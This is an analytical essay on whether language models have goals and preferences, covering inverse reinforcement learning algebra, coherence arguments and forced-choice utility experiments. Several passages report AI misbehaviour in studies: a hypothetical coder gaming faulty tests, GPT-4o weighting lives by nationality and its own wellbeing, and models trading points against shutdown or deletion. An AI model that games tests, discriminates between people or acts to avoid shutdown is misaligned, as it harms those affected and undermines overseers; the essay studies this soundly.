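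Training a model to predict the next token can give it tendencies that matter in practice, but these need not be desires. A model trained on a lot of text about treacherous AI might write treacherous replies just because it predicts that an AI would write them.

### Sutton and Patel on whether prediction is a goal

In his 2025 interview with Patel, Richard Sutton says that having a goal is the essence of intelligence, and asks what a language model's goal is supposed to be. Patel answers that it is next-token prediction. Sutton replies that this isn't a goal, because predicting incoming tokens doesn't change them or anything else in the world.

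This is accurate about pretraining. But shortly before, Sutton had described the next token as an action, what the model should say, and not as the world's response to an action. That description fits a model in use much better, because each token the model produces becomes part of the text it has to continue.

It is also possible to have the goal of predicting something you can't influence. An astronomer can't affect an eclipse, but she may want to get its timing right, and she can check her figures or borrow a better telescope to do so. A network in pretraining can't look anything up or spend longer on a difficult token, so even if it wanted to predict well, it could do nothing toward that goal except make the prediction.

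Patel then brings up models that developers have trained further by reinforcement learning on mathematics. One had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and he says it does seem to have the goal of getting problems right. Sutton grants that in mathematics such systems "can have a goal to find the proof", but he thinks mathematics is a special case because the empirical world has to be learned. In the podcast with Sequoia Capital, he adds that in games and mathematics we already know what each move does, so a system can plan without first learning how its world works.

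That is a doubt about how far the method will extend, and it gives no reason to deny that these models pursue proofs. The two men disagree less than they seem to about whether a language model can have a goal.

### What the network learns in order to predict

In a 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that people who say AI only predicts the next token confuse the training process with what it produces. He compares training to evolution and also to human learning. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain learns largely by predicting what its senses will register next and correcting itself when it is wrong. Children might learn to add partly because adding helps them predict the teacher's next word after "three plus three is". If the theory is right, learning by prediction can't rule out thinking or wanting, since people do both.

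He also describes research at Anthropic on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which is next-token prediction because a line break is a token. The network represents its position in the line with patterns of activity that form helices in a six-dimensional space, and it makes comparisons by rotating them. This is more like measuring the line than remembering which words usually come last.

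The example is good evidence that a network trained to predict can do more than look up frequencies, but measuring a line isn't evidence of wanting anything. The comparison with brains has a similar gap. People learn by prediction and have desires, but this doesn't show that prediction produced the desires, because evolution also gave people hunger, pain and so on. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten makes the related point that the prediction framing leaves out the motives for producing a token.

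In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that predicting what people write can take more ability than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors, and one line reads "8633, 89, 97". The page's writer only had to multiply 89 by 97, but a network predicting what follows "8633" has to factorise that number to give "89" a high probability. Similarly, predicting which mistake someone will make requires an understanding of her that she doesn't need in order to make it.

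Predicting a jealous husband's next remark may likewise require understanding what he wants and suspects, but it doesn't require feeling jealous. Yudkowsky says it would be surprising if these networks ended up thinking as people do, and concludes that they are predictors, not imitators or (as janus calls them) simulators. One commenter objected that the argument shows only that the *training task* is prediction, while the title calls the trained network a predictor. The objection seems right, and it identifies the gap between Alexander's two levels.

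### The training objective and the network's aims

It helps to keep three claims apart:

- The training process has an objective.
- The trained network represents that objective.
- The trained network pursues something.

Pretraining has an objective in the sense that it adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Whether the network represents the loss is a separate question. Many chatbots can explain cross-entropy because their training text covers it, but that doesn't mean they use it to decide what to output. A network would be using it if it calculated the expected loss of several outputs and chose the one with the lowest. It doesn't need to do this, because a network that has simply learned to give X a probability of 0.7 in contexts where X comes next 70% of the time already has the lowest possible loss there.

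A network might also pursue something other than its training objective. Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* illustrates this with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had descendants, partly through a sex drive, which reliably led to reproduction until contraception became available. A rabbit looks for food and mates, presumably without any idea of reproduction. So an animal can pursue things without representing what its ancestors were selected for.

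The training objective therefore shows neither that a network has the goal of predicting tokens, as Patel's first answer suggests, nor that the network wants nothing.

### What reward changes

Reinforcement learning trains a model to maximise its average reward rather than to match the frequencies in human text. Suppose developers sample a token from the model and give a reward of 1 for X and 0 for Y. The average reward equals the probability of X, so training pushes that probability toward 100%, however often people write Y. Even a reward for guessing the next word of a human text would have this effect. If people write X 70% of the time and Y 30%, and the model gets one point for each correct guess, matching those frequencies earns 0.58 points on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while always guessing X earns 0.7. Both rewards therefore favour a lean toward X that the cross-entropy loss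 would penalise. In practice, developers often limit this lean by adding a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

The model's influence on later text now matters too, because training favours early tokens that tend to lead to a high score. A model learning to prove theorems might begin by checking small cases, because attempts that start that way succeed more often. Pretraining would make that opening more likely only if people often wrote it.

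Reward also makes some things more useful for the network to represent, such as whether a proof is valid or which answers a rater will like. These differ from the reward itself, which usually doesn't appear in the text the model reads. A model could also learn to represent the reward, for example if it inferred from a prompt that it was in training and worked out what the scorer checks, but it can often score highly without doing that.

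Reinforcement learning seems to make pursuit more likely, because the obstacles in a long task vary between attempts, and a system that keeps looking for a way through will often succeed where a fixed routine fails. Gillen used to think that reinforcement learning was more likely to produce goal-directedness, but in *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform* he says this was wrong for highly capable systems. He thinks that any system able to do research needs some goal-directedness. If so, even a base model would need it once it could predict researchers well enough to do their work. This is an argument, not an experimental result, and the goal might still belong to the researcher the model was writing as, rather than to the model.

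Even when reward leads a network to pursue something, that may not be the thing that earned the reward. Training strengthens whatever went on in the network before a high reward, and more than one aim could have produced the same actions. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the researchers rewarded the network only for getting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the network often ran past it to the right-hand end.

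A language model rewarded when its programs pass their tests might come to want working software, passing tests or a satisfied user. It might also pick up good programming habits with no aim behind them. During training, all of these could lead to the same programs. We could start to tell them apart by giving the model a task with a faulty test. A model that wanted the software to work should point out the fault or ask about it, while one that only wanted the tests to pass would write code that passed the faulty test. Habits are harder to identify, because they might include reporting faulty tests, as good programmers do.

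## Reading preferences into any predictor

A base model never receives a reward, but mathematically it behaves exactly like a system that maximizes reward. This follows from fairly simple algebra, and it is the strongest mathematical case for saying that any text predictor has preferences. The algebra is correct, but the same argument would equally give preferences to a loaded die.

### From probabilities to rewards

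The algebra comes from maximum-entropy, or "soft", reinforcement learning, in which a system receives a reward for each action plus a bonus for being unpredictable. The bonus for an action it gave probability π is −ln π, which is larger for less likely actions.

For a language model, let s be the text so far, a the next token and s′ the text with that token added. The value of choosing a is the reward it earns now plus the value of the text it leads to:

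q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s′)

When the text has ended there is nothing left to earn, so V is 0.

Choosing a earns q(s,a) plus the bonus. If one token earned more in total than another, the system would gain by choosing it more often, and doing so would shrink that token's bonus. Under the best policy, therefore, every token earns the same total, which is the value of the text so far:

q(s,a) − ln π(a|s) = V(s)

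Rearranging gives π(a|s) = exp(q(s,a) − V(s)). The probabilities must add up to 1, so

V(s) = ln Σ exp q(s,a)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. Together these equations make up the soft Bellman relation. They make the policy a softmax of q, just as a language model's probabilities at temperature 1 are a softmax of its logits. We can therefore treat the logits as values of q and work backwards to a reward for each token, r(s,a) = q(s,a) − V(s′).

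V depends on every possible continuation. Suppose a reply can start with X or Y, and neither is worth any points by itself. X has three possible endings worth 1 point each, and Y has one ending worth 2. V is then about 2.10 after X and 2 after Y, so the system starts with X 52% of the time, even though the highest-scoring reply starts with Y.

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) prove in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* that, for any next-token model, each set of logits corresponds to exactly one set of token rewards, and vice versa. A complete response's score is the sum of its token rewards. A softmax over the scores of all possible responses gives each response the same probability as generating it token by token. Blondel and colleagues conclude that a next-token model can in principle look ahead, because its logits have to include V, which is computed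 from the rewards of all possible continuations.

Their proof treats logits and rewards as enormous tables that can hold any numbers. Getting rewards from logits takes little computation, but getting logits from rewards means summing over every possible continuation, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. A real network can only approximate the result. The researchers ran their experiments on models small enough that they could do the sums exactly. The proof also doesn't imply that a language model computes a score for the whole reply anywhere. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes models that generate one token at a time as giving up that overall score.

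In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) make the bolder claim that any model trained by next-token prediction already contains a latent reward function. They rely on inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. One such method searches for the q that makes the recorded behaviour most probable. Pretraining solves the same problem by searching for the logits that make the training text most probable, so the logits are already a solution. On this view, training a network to predict what people write is also a way of working out what they were trying to achieve.

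### Reversing the rewards

Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 0.9 and "B" a probability of 0.1. The gap between their logits is ln 9, or about 2.2, and it is tempting to say that the model prefers writing "A" by 2.2 points. But the soft Bellman relation also gives

r(s,a) = ln π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′)

and we can choose V freely for every text that hasn't ended. Here are the rewards for two choices of V, with V(s) set to 0 in both.

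| Token | Probability | Reward if V is 0 after either token | Reward if V is 5 after "A" and 0 after "B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | −0.11 | −5.11 |
| B | 0.1 | −2.30 | −2.30 |

With the first choice of rewards, writing "A" earns 2.2 points more than writing "B". With the second, it earns 2.8 points less, but the model is still more likely to write "A" because the tokens after it earn an extra 5. Similarly, someone who goes to the dentist might enjoy the visit, or might hate it but want healthy teeth. The model's probabilities are the same in both cases, so we couldn't tell from any amount of its text which rewards are right.

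This doesn't contradict Blondel and colleagues, because their one-to-one mapping is between rewards and *logits*. Adding 5 to every logit that follows "A" changes V there but doesn't change the probabilities. The cross-entropy loss used in pretraining depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same for any choice of these constants.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. In ordinary reinforcement learning, without the bonus for unpredictability, that set always includes a reward of zero for everything, since every policy is then as good as any other. The bonus rules out the zero reward for most policies, but many other reward functions remain possible. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that if a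 policy assigns every action some probability, then whatever values we choose for V, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the policy.

More evidence can narrow the choice of reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that we can recover the reward up to a constant if we see a system pursue it in sufficiently different environments, or while discounting later rewards at two different rates. Plain text generation offers only one environment, because adding a token always has the same effect. An agent system offers more, since we can change what its commands do. But the method assumes that the system finds the best policy for each environment. If the system carries on as before when we change what its commands do, we will infer the wrong reward.

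The choice among compatible rewards matters when the reward is applied in a new environment. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites work on how much performance suffers when that choice is arbitrary.

### What the whole-response score contains

Li and colleagues accept that nobody can recover the true reward, even with full knowledge of the policy. They rely instead on the score for a complete response, which doesn't have this problem. When we add up the rewards for all its tokens, each V appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, apart from the first and last. The last is 0, which leaves

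score = ln P(response) + V(prompt)

V(prompt) is the same for every response to that prompt, so it can't affect their order. Saying that the model prefers one response to another then means only that it gives the first a higher probability.

The same method assigns preferences to a loaded die. If the die lands on six half the time and on each of the other faces 10% of the time, six scores higher than any other face by ln 5, or about 1.6. The die's behavior is also the best possible policy for a system that earns 1.6 extra points for a six and a bonus for being unpredictable, but these descriptions add nothing to what we knew about the die.

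The scores also rank texts rather than their meanings. Suppose someone asks a model whether a bridge is open, and it assigns 40% probability to the reply "No." and 6% to each of ten ways of saying yes. "No." has the highest score, even though a sampled reply is more likely to mean yes. Length also affects the score. A reply of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a log-probability of about −10.5, so it scores lower than a one-token reply with a probability of 0.01, whose log-probability is about −4.6.

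Li and colleagues used log-probabilities from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to judge which of two responses was better on a benchmark called RM-Bench, and got 70.2% right on average. The best purpose-built reward model in their comparison got 70.1%, and the best other method that needed no extra training got 64.6%. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a post-trained model, so we can't tell how much of this accuracy came from next-token prediction on ordinary text.

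The ranking also depended heavily on the prompt. In another test, which covered preferences from four fields, the model favoured the preferred answer in 77% of the academic pairs when given an instruction suited to academic work. An instruction suited to entertainment reduced this to 30%, so the model usually favoured the other answer. Any preference here seems to come from the prompt at least as much as from the network.

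In a third experiment, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with its own log-probabilities as the reward. Its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. This improvement doesn't require the model to have had a hidden goal. Rewarding a model for its own log-probability makes its likely responses even more likely, much as lowering the temperature does for single tokens. If the model's more typical solutions are more often correct, its score will rise. Li and colleagues warn that the same process could amplify false or harmful patterns the model has learned.

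The theory also assumes that the people who wrote the training text were all following the best policy for one reward function. Real writers differ, like the drivers whose habits the imitating car mixed together. Even if the assumption were true, the theorem would show that the model ranks responses roughly as the *writers'* reward does, but not whether the model cares about that reward.

### Preferences and mistakes

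So far, the algebra has assumed that the system is good at getting what it wants. People often aren't, and researchers who infer preferences from human choices usually allow for this with a formula that Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call Boltzmann rationality:

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × expected utility)

A β of 0 means choosing at random, and a very large β means nearly always choosing the best option. Choices alone determine only β multiplied by the utility, so the loaded die could have a utility gap of 1.6 and a β of 1, or a gap of 16 and a β of 0.1. If β can also be negative, the die might prefer other numbers to sixes but tend to choose what it prefers less.

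It is hard to rule out in general that a model wants the opposite of what it chooses. A model that always picks the shorter list might want short lists and be good at getting them, want long lists and always choose wrongly, or want nothing and follow a fixed rule. The usual way to decide between such explanations is to prefer the simplest. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that this doesn't help. Turning "wants short lists and chooses well" into "wants long lists and chooses badly" takes only two changes of sign, so the second explanation is hardly any longer than the first.

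We avoid this problem with other people by assuming that they are roughly like us. We think that a chess player who loses was trying to win, because we know what it is like to overlook a bishop. It is less clear what we can justifiably assume about a language model, since its mistakes are often unlike ours. The problem matters a lot if we want to satisfy the model's preferences, but it may matter less if we only want to predict what the model will do, because both explanations predict the same choices.

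### Coherence arguments

Another common way to derive a utility function starts from the losses that inconsistent preferences can cause. Suppose a shopper prefers pears to plums, apples to pears, and plums to apples. Starting with a plum, she pays a penny to swap it for a pear, another to swap the pear for an apple, and a third to swap the apple for a plum. She ends up with a plum again and is three pence poorer. Various theorems generalise this to show, roughly, that an agent that never accepts such a sure loss must choose as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Some people have inferred that a very capable AI will pursue goals, since it presumably won't waste resources like this.

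Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* rejects this inference because any behaviour maximises *some* utility function. A die roll, for example, maximises a function that gives the highest score to whichever face came up. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* agrees that coherence is consistent with any history of behaviour. A coin sorter perfectly maximises a function that gives it a point whenever a coin drops through the first hole that fits. Even the shopper has a utility function if we count "an apple instead of a pear" and "an apple instead of a plum" as different outcomes.

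People who defend coherence arguments mostly accept this point but think it leaves something out. Fernandez, in *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, calls Shah's argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that there is pressure toward goal-directed behaviour, though no logical guarantee of it. If the shopper cares about her money, she has a reason to sort out her preferences once she notices she is losing it. A company might replace a purchasing program that kept making money-losing trades like hers.

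This seems right for systems that already care about something they can lose, or whose owners do, but it gives little reason to expect goals in a base model. Pretraining penalizes inconsistent answers only if they make the model's predictions worse. If the people who wrote the training text had cyclic preferences, a model would lower its loss by learning the cycle. The pressure to be consistent is greater on an agent system that manages a budget, since it can run out of money.

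Coherence is a real test only if we decide in advance what the utility function may depend on. In the studies of patients with frontal damage, it could depend only on the snacks or pictures themselves. If every trial had counted as a new kind of outcome, nobody could have failed.

### When an implied reward is informative

We can learn more from a post-trained model's log-probabilities if we compare them with those of the model it came from. Suppose the original model gives X a probability of 20% and Y 80%. Developers then train it with a reward that is 2 points higher for X and an equally weighted penalty for moving away from the original probabilities. As Blondel and colleagues explain, the best policy multiplies each original probability by exp(reward) and rescales the results to add up to 1. X now gets 65%. Its log-probability goes from 1.39 below Y's to 0.61 above it, a change of 2,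 which equals the difference in reward.

The change in log-probability can therefore reveal what the training rewarded, if the training got close to the best policy. Researchers call a model used this way an implicit reward model. An *explicit* reward model has a small extra layer that computes a score from the network's internal representation of the response. Developers can train both kinds from the same network on the same pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

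Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this with six models of roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* The implicit versions were generally worse at ranking paraphrased or translated responses. On mathematics and code, which were new subjects for both kinds, the implicit versions did about as well or better. Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness to the implicit models' reliance on particular tokens. Training that raises one response's score may leave a paraphrase's score unchanged or even lower it.

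They also tested a rival explanation, that implicit reward models do worse because they have to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. The task was to distinguish valid routes, which visit every point in a network once and return to the start, from invalid ones. An implicit reward model scored the valid route higher in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, but it didn't produce a single valid route when asked to generate them. An implied reward can evidently rank outcomes well even when the model can't produce the better ones.

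The problem with paraphrases is more serious for anyone looking for preferences, because a preference ordering should stay the same when the options are reworded. The explicit models' better results suggest that the network represents what a response means, but that its log-probabilities are a poor guide to that meaning.

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a reward function as a succinct account of an agent's preferences that can carry over to new settings. This suggests that any utility function we attribute to a language model should also be succinct and able to carry over to new settings.

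An explanation in terms of preferences should be simpler than the behaviour it explains. Twenty outcomes make 190 pairs, so a full record of how often a model picks each option over another needs 190 numbers. If a utility function with only 20 numbers reproduces that record, the choices have some structure. Researchers have fitted such utilities to the choices that models state. But scoring each response by its log-probability takes one number for every possible response, as many as the probabilities the score is supposed to explain.

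A preference attributed to a system should also predict choices that nobody used to fit it, such as pairs left out of the data or the same pairs in different words. Suppose we swap the six and the one painted on a loaded die that kept landing on six. A preference for six predicts that it will still land on six, but it will land on one. The cost function of a self-driving car's planner does much better, because its few weights predict what the car will do behind vans it has never encountered.

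The way researchers fit the function matters too. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) describes a method for inferring a simple reward function from the outputs of a post-trained model. It penalises any function that scores toxic outputs above non-toxic ones. If the inferred function favours non-toxic text, that is partly because of this penalty, so it is weaker evidence about what the model itself favours.

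A utility function that met both requirements would be good evidence of a preference ordering, but it could still describe someone else's desires. For example, a network might learn to predict the moves of one strong chess player. A very simple function, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, would predict the network's moves quite well in new positions. If we then announced that whoever gives checkmate loses, the player would start avoiding checkmate, but a network whose only input is the board would keep playing for it.

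## Forced-choice experiments

Researchers show a model pairs of outcomes and make it pick one from each pair, to test whether a simple utility function predicts its choices. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known of these experiments and concludes that language models have value systems, which become more coherent in larger models. Later experiments used more demanding tests and found less coherence.

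### From answers to utilities

The prompt in that study presents two options as observations about the state of the world and asks which implied state the model would prefer. The options might be "You receive a kayak" and "You receive $10", and the model must reply with only "A" or "B". Mazeika and colleagues usually asked each question ten times at temperature 1. They also swapped the order of the options and combined the answers from both orders.

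They then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assumes that the utility of an outcome varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ, with a variance σ², and that whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment wins. This gives

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50%, 1 into 84% and −1 into 16%.

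Suppose the outcomes are $10, a kayak and a horse, and we ask the model about each pair 20 times, ten in each order. It chooses the kayak over the $10 in 16 trials (80%) and the horse over the kayak in 14 (70%). If we assume every variance is ½, the denominator is 1. Φ(0.84) is about 80% and Φ(0.52) is about 70%. If we set the utility of the $10 to 0, the kayak's utility is therefore 0.84 and the horse's is 0.84 + 0.52 = 1.36.

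We haven't used the comparison between the horse and the $10 yet, so we can test the fit on it. Φ(1.36) ≈ 0.91, so the horse should win about 18 of 20 trials. If it does, a single scale accounts for all three pairs. If it wins only 5, the majority choices form a cycle, and no set of utilities can reproduce them. A model that always answers "A" would split every pair 10–10, so all three outcomes would get the same utility.

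Random answers would do badly on this test because flipping a coin once for each pair would, on average, produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options.

### Coherence in larger models

Mazeika and colleagues used 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving $10 to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They report testing 18 open and 5 proprietary models, although their appendix lists 28 open ones. All were chat models, so the results don't cover base models. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they asked about only some pairs, concentrating on outcomes with similar utilities and few comparisons so far.

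Models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, chose more decisively and produced fewer cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sets of three outcomes formed a cycle. The fitted utilities also predicted the choices of more capable models more accurately. The fit uses only two numbers per outcome, 1,000 in all, so it simplifies the data, unlike the utility functions that fit any behaviour.

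More capable models also gave uncertain outcomes utilities closer to their expected utility, the average of the possible results' utilities weighted by probability. For example, if receiving $100 has a utility of 2 and receiving nothing has a utility of 0, a 50% chance of $100 should have a utility of 1. The same trend appeared when models had to estimate the probabilities themselves, as when they rated a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election and then each possible Democratic winner.

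These results are good evidence that the larger models' stated preferences form an ordering, but weaker evidence about whose ordering it is. More capable models had more similar utilities, even when different companies made them, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping pretraining data is the reason. They also had Llama 3.3 70B answer as various American politicians by starting the prompt with a sentence such as "You are Joe Biden." Its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, but the correlation between its utilities as Sanders and as Donald Trump was only 0.13. The default assistant's ranking may therefore be just the one the network gives when the prompt doesn't specify a persona.

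One result could bear on whether models endorse their preferences. Mazeika and colleagues added outcomes in which the model's preference between two things would later be reversed. Larger models tended to dislike these outcomes more when the preference was strong. But the models were only answering questions about described changes, and Mazeika and colleagues say they have no evidence here of models actively resisting changes to their values.

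### Means and ends

People value some things mainly for what they lead to. To test whether models do too, Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two final ones. In one, working hard for a promotion makes it more likely. If the good ending has a utility of 1 and the bad ending has a utility of 0, a starting state that leads to the good ending 70% of the time should have a utility of 0.7.

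For each scenario, the researchers looked for the values of the two endings that best explained all four utilities. The remaining error was smaller in larger models. The error was much larger when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, so that working hard made promotion less likely, so flexible fitting alone doesn't explain the result.

This does not show that the models value hard work *because* it leads to promotion. People who write about careers generally approve of both, and a model that had learned this approval from their writing would also rate hard work highly. To test whether a desire for promotion motivates the rating, we could tell the model about a company that promotes people by lottery and see whether it rates hard work lower there.

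In another test, models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time. This test requires more than choosing a letter, but models still only have to say what they would do, so it doesn't show whether the same preferences affect their effort or advice.

### Exchange rates between lives

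The most widely discussed results concern human lives. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between different numbers of lives in different countries, and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

Here N is the number of lives, a is how strongly the model responds to that number, and b is its starting level for that country. The researchers calculated an exchange rate between two countries by finding the numbers of lives that gave them equal utility. GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued about ten Christian lives the same as one atheist life, and put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers note that the model may deny favouring one country's people if asked directly.

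These exchange rates can look extreme even when the choices behind them are not. Suppose a is 0.2 for two countries, and b is 0.46 higher for the first. Ten lives in the second country then match one in the first, because 0.2 × ln 10 is 0.46. But if the numbers of lives are equal and the variances are ½ again, the model picks the first country only 68% of the time. With a at 1 and the same difference in b, the exchange rate would be 1.6 to 1. A large exchange rate can therefore come from a moderate preference for one country in a model that barely responds to how many people are saved. Ignoring the number of people saved is also a fault, but it is different from valuing an American at a tenth of a Japanese person.

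The prompt may add to the problem because it asks about the state of the world that each option *implies*, so the model might treat the options as news. A person's recovery from a serious illness could be better news in a country with few hospitals than in a rich country, since it is more surprising and may mean that care there has improved. The model also can't answer that the lives count equally.

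The lean towards one country could still cause harm, since a system that allocated medical supplies might act on it. If the model's stated position is that all lives are equal but its choices still favour one country, that is some evidence that it doesn't endorse equality as a value.

### Order, wording and answer format

In one example, GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car. It answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was raised to $10,000, and the car in both orders when the amount was lowered to $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always answering "A" is a way of expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't allow a tie. In close cases, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, which made the fitted utilities better at predicting comparisons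 not used to fit them.

This agrees with what Buchanan and Foster found about close choices, but it is less convincing for a model with a lean as extreme as Llama 3.3 70B's in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Averaging would remove that lean too, but the model's preferences would be hard to identify because so few of its answers would depend on the options.

Mazeika and colleagues also tried asking the questions in seven languages, with different wordings, typos, different option labels, and long stretches of programming text beforehand. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated across these variations. By contrast, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reported in 2025 that models' apparent cultural values changed greatly with the format of the questions.

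Both findings can be right. A list that includes both a small gift and an asteroid impact has some very large differences in utility, which keep the correlation high even if many close comparisons change. Questions about culture are more often close calls, so a change in format could reverse many answers without reversing any strong preference. If this explanation is correct, the ordering is real but coarse, and we should trust it more when the options differ greatly than when they are close, as with two customs.

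### Ladders of small improvements

If you prefer a kayak to a horse, you should also prefer a better kayak to the horse. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested whether models' choices follow this rule. The researchers took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, varying one property. People checked these "ladders" and had 35 revised. A second model, GPT-5.5, then judged whether the steps were in a clear order, and 100 ladders remained.

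One ladder has seven steps, each describing how a person feels for ten minutes, from a faint flicker of contentment to feeling happier than ever before. The researchers compared each step with the same 30 alternatives, 20 times each, with the options in both orders. The model should choose each step over a given alternative at least as often as it chose the step below. If the percentage falls from one step to the next, the seven results for that alternative fail the test.

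The slides for *Incoherent Values?* show a failure by GLM-4.5 Hybrid when choosing between a person's happiness and saving one alligator from death. The model became less likely to choose the person's happiness when it rose from mild to ordinary, and again when it rose from the person's previous peak to a new one.

Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of the series passed. The table gives the percentages for models tested both with and without written reasoning.

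| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Reasoning helped every GPT-5.4 model a lot, but it made GLM-4.5 Hybrid worse. Larger models didn't consistently do better. GPT-5.4 did worse than its Mini version, and the small Llama 3.1 8B passed 60% without reasoning. These results count against the claim that coherence grows with scale, although Ajayi and colleagues point out that companies often train small models on the outputs of large ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

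The test is very strict. If a model prefers one step to the alligator in 95% of trials and the next step in 90%, the series fails, even though there is no cycle. A cycle requires the percentage to fall from above 50% to below it. A model can also pass without responding to the steps at all, because a flat series never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score in the study, and its average percentages were notably flat.

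For a similar reason, the score of 10.1% for GLM-4.5's base model supports the idea that a base model is a mixture of many personas less strongly than stated in the slides. The researchers scored this model by its log-probabilities, which are so finely graded that even a tiny dip counts as a failure. Seven different numbers in random order would rise all the way only once in 5,040 tries, so 10.1% is far above chance. The closest steadily rising or falling curve also fitted the base model's results about as well as such curves fitted the results of the best chat models.

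Other measurements in the study also point to an ordering. Ajayi and colleagues fitted a simple model to 80% of the comparisons and used it to predict the rest. When they paired a trial in which the language model chose the ladder option with one in which it didn't, the prediction was higher for the first about 92% of the time, compared with 66% when they shuffled the steps.

However, random noise can't fully explain the failures. When models chose between two steps from the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. They should have made more mistakes there if they had only a vague sense of which step described greater happiness. How models rank the steps seems to depend on what the steps are compared with. Two steps from the same ladder differ only in how happy the person is, whereas a choice between a person's happiness and an alligator's life gives the model much else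 to respond to.

People also choose inconsistently. In 1998, Christopher Hsee reported that people would pay more for seven ounces of ice cream overflowing a small cup than for eight ounces in a cup too big for it, provided they saw only one of them. When they saw both, they valued the larger serving more. Ajayi and colleagues expect a coherent model to pass nearly 100% of the time, but they don't report how people score on the ladders. Even the healthy volunteers in Yu and colleagues' study, who faced much simpler choices, sometimes went against their own rankings.

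### Trading points for survival

A model might rank outcomes in the wider world without weighing anything that would happen to itself. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) describes a game in which a model picks 1, 2 or 3 and gets that many points. In the prompt, the researchers tell the model that its goal is to get as many points as possible, but that picking 3 will have an unwelcome consequence, such as a period of shutdown, less computing power or a chance of deletion. In one version, they instead offer free time for picking 2. They varied the severity of the consequence, or the amount of free time, from 0 to 10 and asked the model 50 times at each level.

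Testing eight models on six versions of the game gave 48 combinations. In 23 of them, severity had a statistically significant effect on how often the model picked 3. Mikaelson and colleagues counted only five of the 48 as coherent trade-offs, four with a sharp switch and one with a gradual change. They classed 17 as weak and found no trade-off in the other 26.

Claude Opus 4.1 took the three points only when there was no chance of deletion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept taking them until the chance reached 50%. Both patterns are coherent, though they suggest very different attitudes to risk.

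A model can have a consistent ordering of preferences without showing a trade-off. If it always takes three points, it is doing what the prompt asks, and its choices are consistent. A person playing for money might also ignore a threat she didn't believe. The "weak" category is misleading too. It includes GPT-4o's response to deletion, where the share of trials in which it picked its main option varied by 100 percentage points with severity, because the change wasn't steady enough.

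Some answers do look like reactions to a word. The curve fitted to GPT-4o's choices about shutdown implies that it picked 3 only about 10% of the time even at level 0, where the prompt says there will be no shutdown. A model weighing the consequences should take the points there. The one gradual trade-off, by Gemini 2.5 Pro, is also hard to interpret. It came from the prompt about restricted capabilities, which apparently by mistake defines the ends of its scale as no shutdown and the longest shutdown imaginable.

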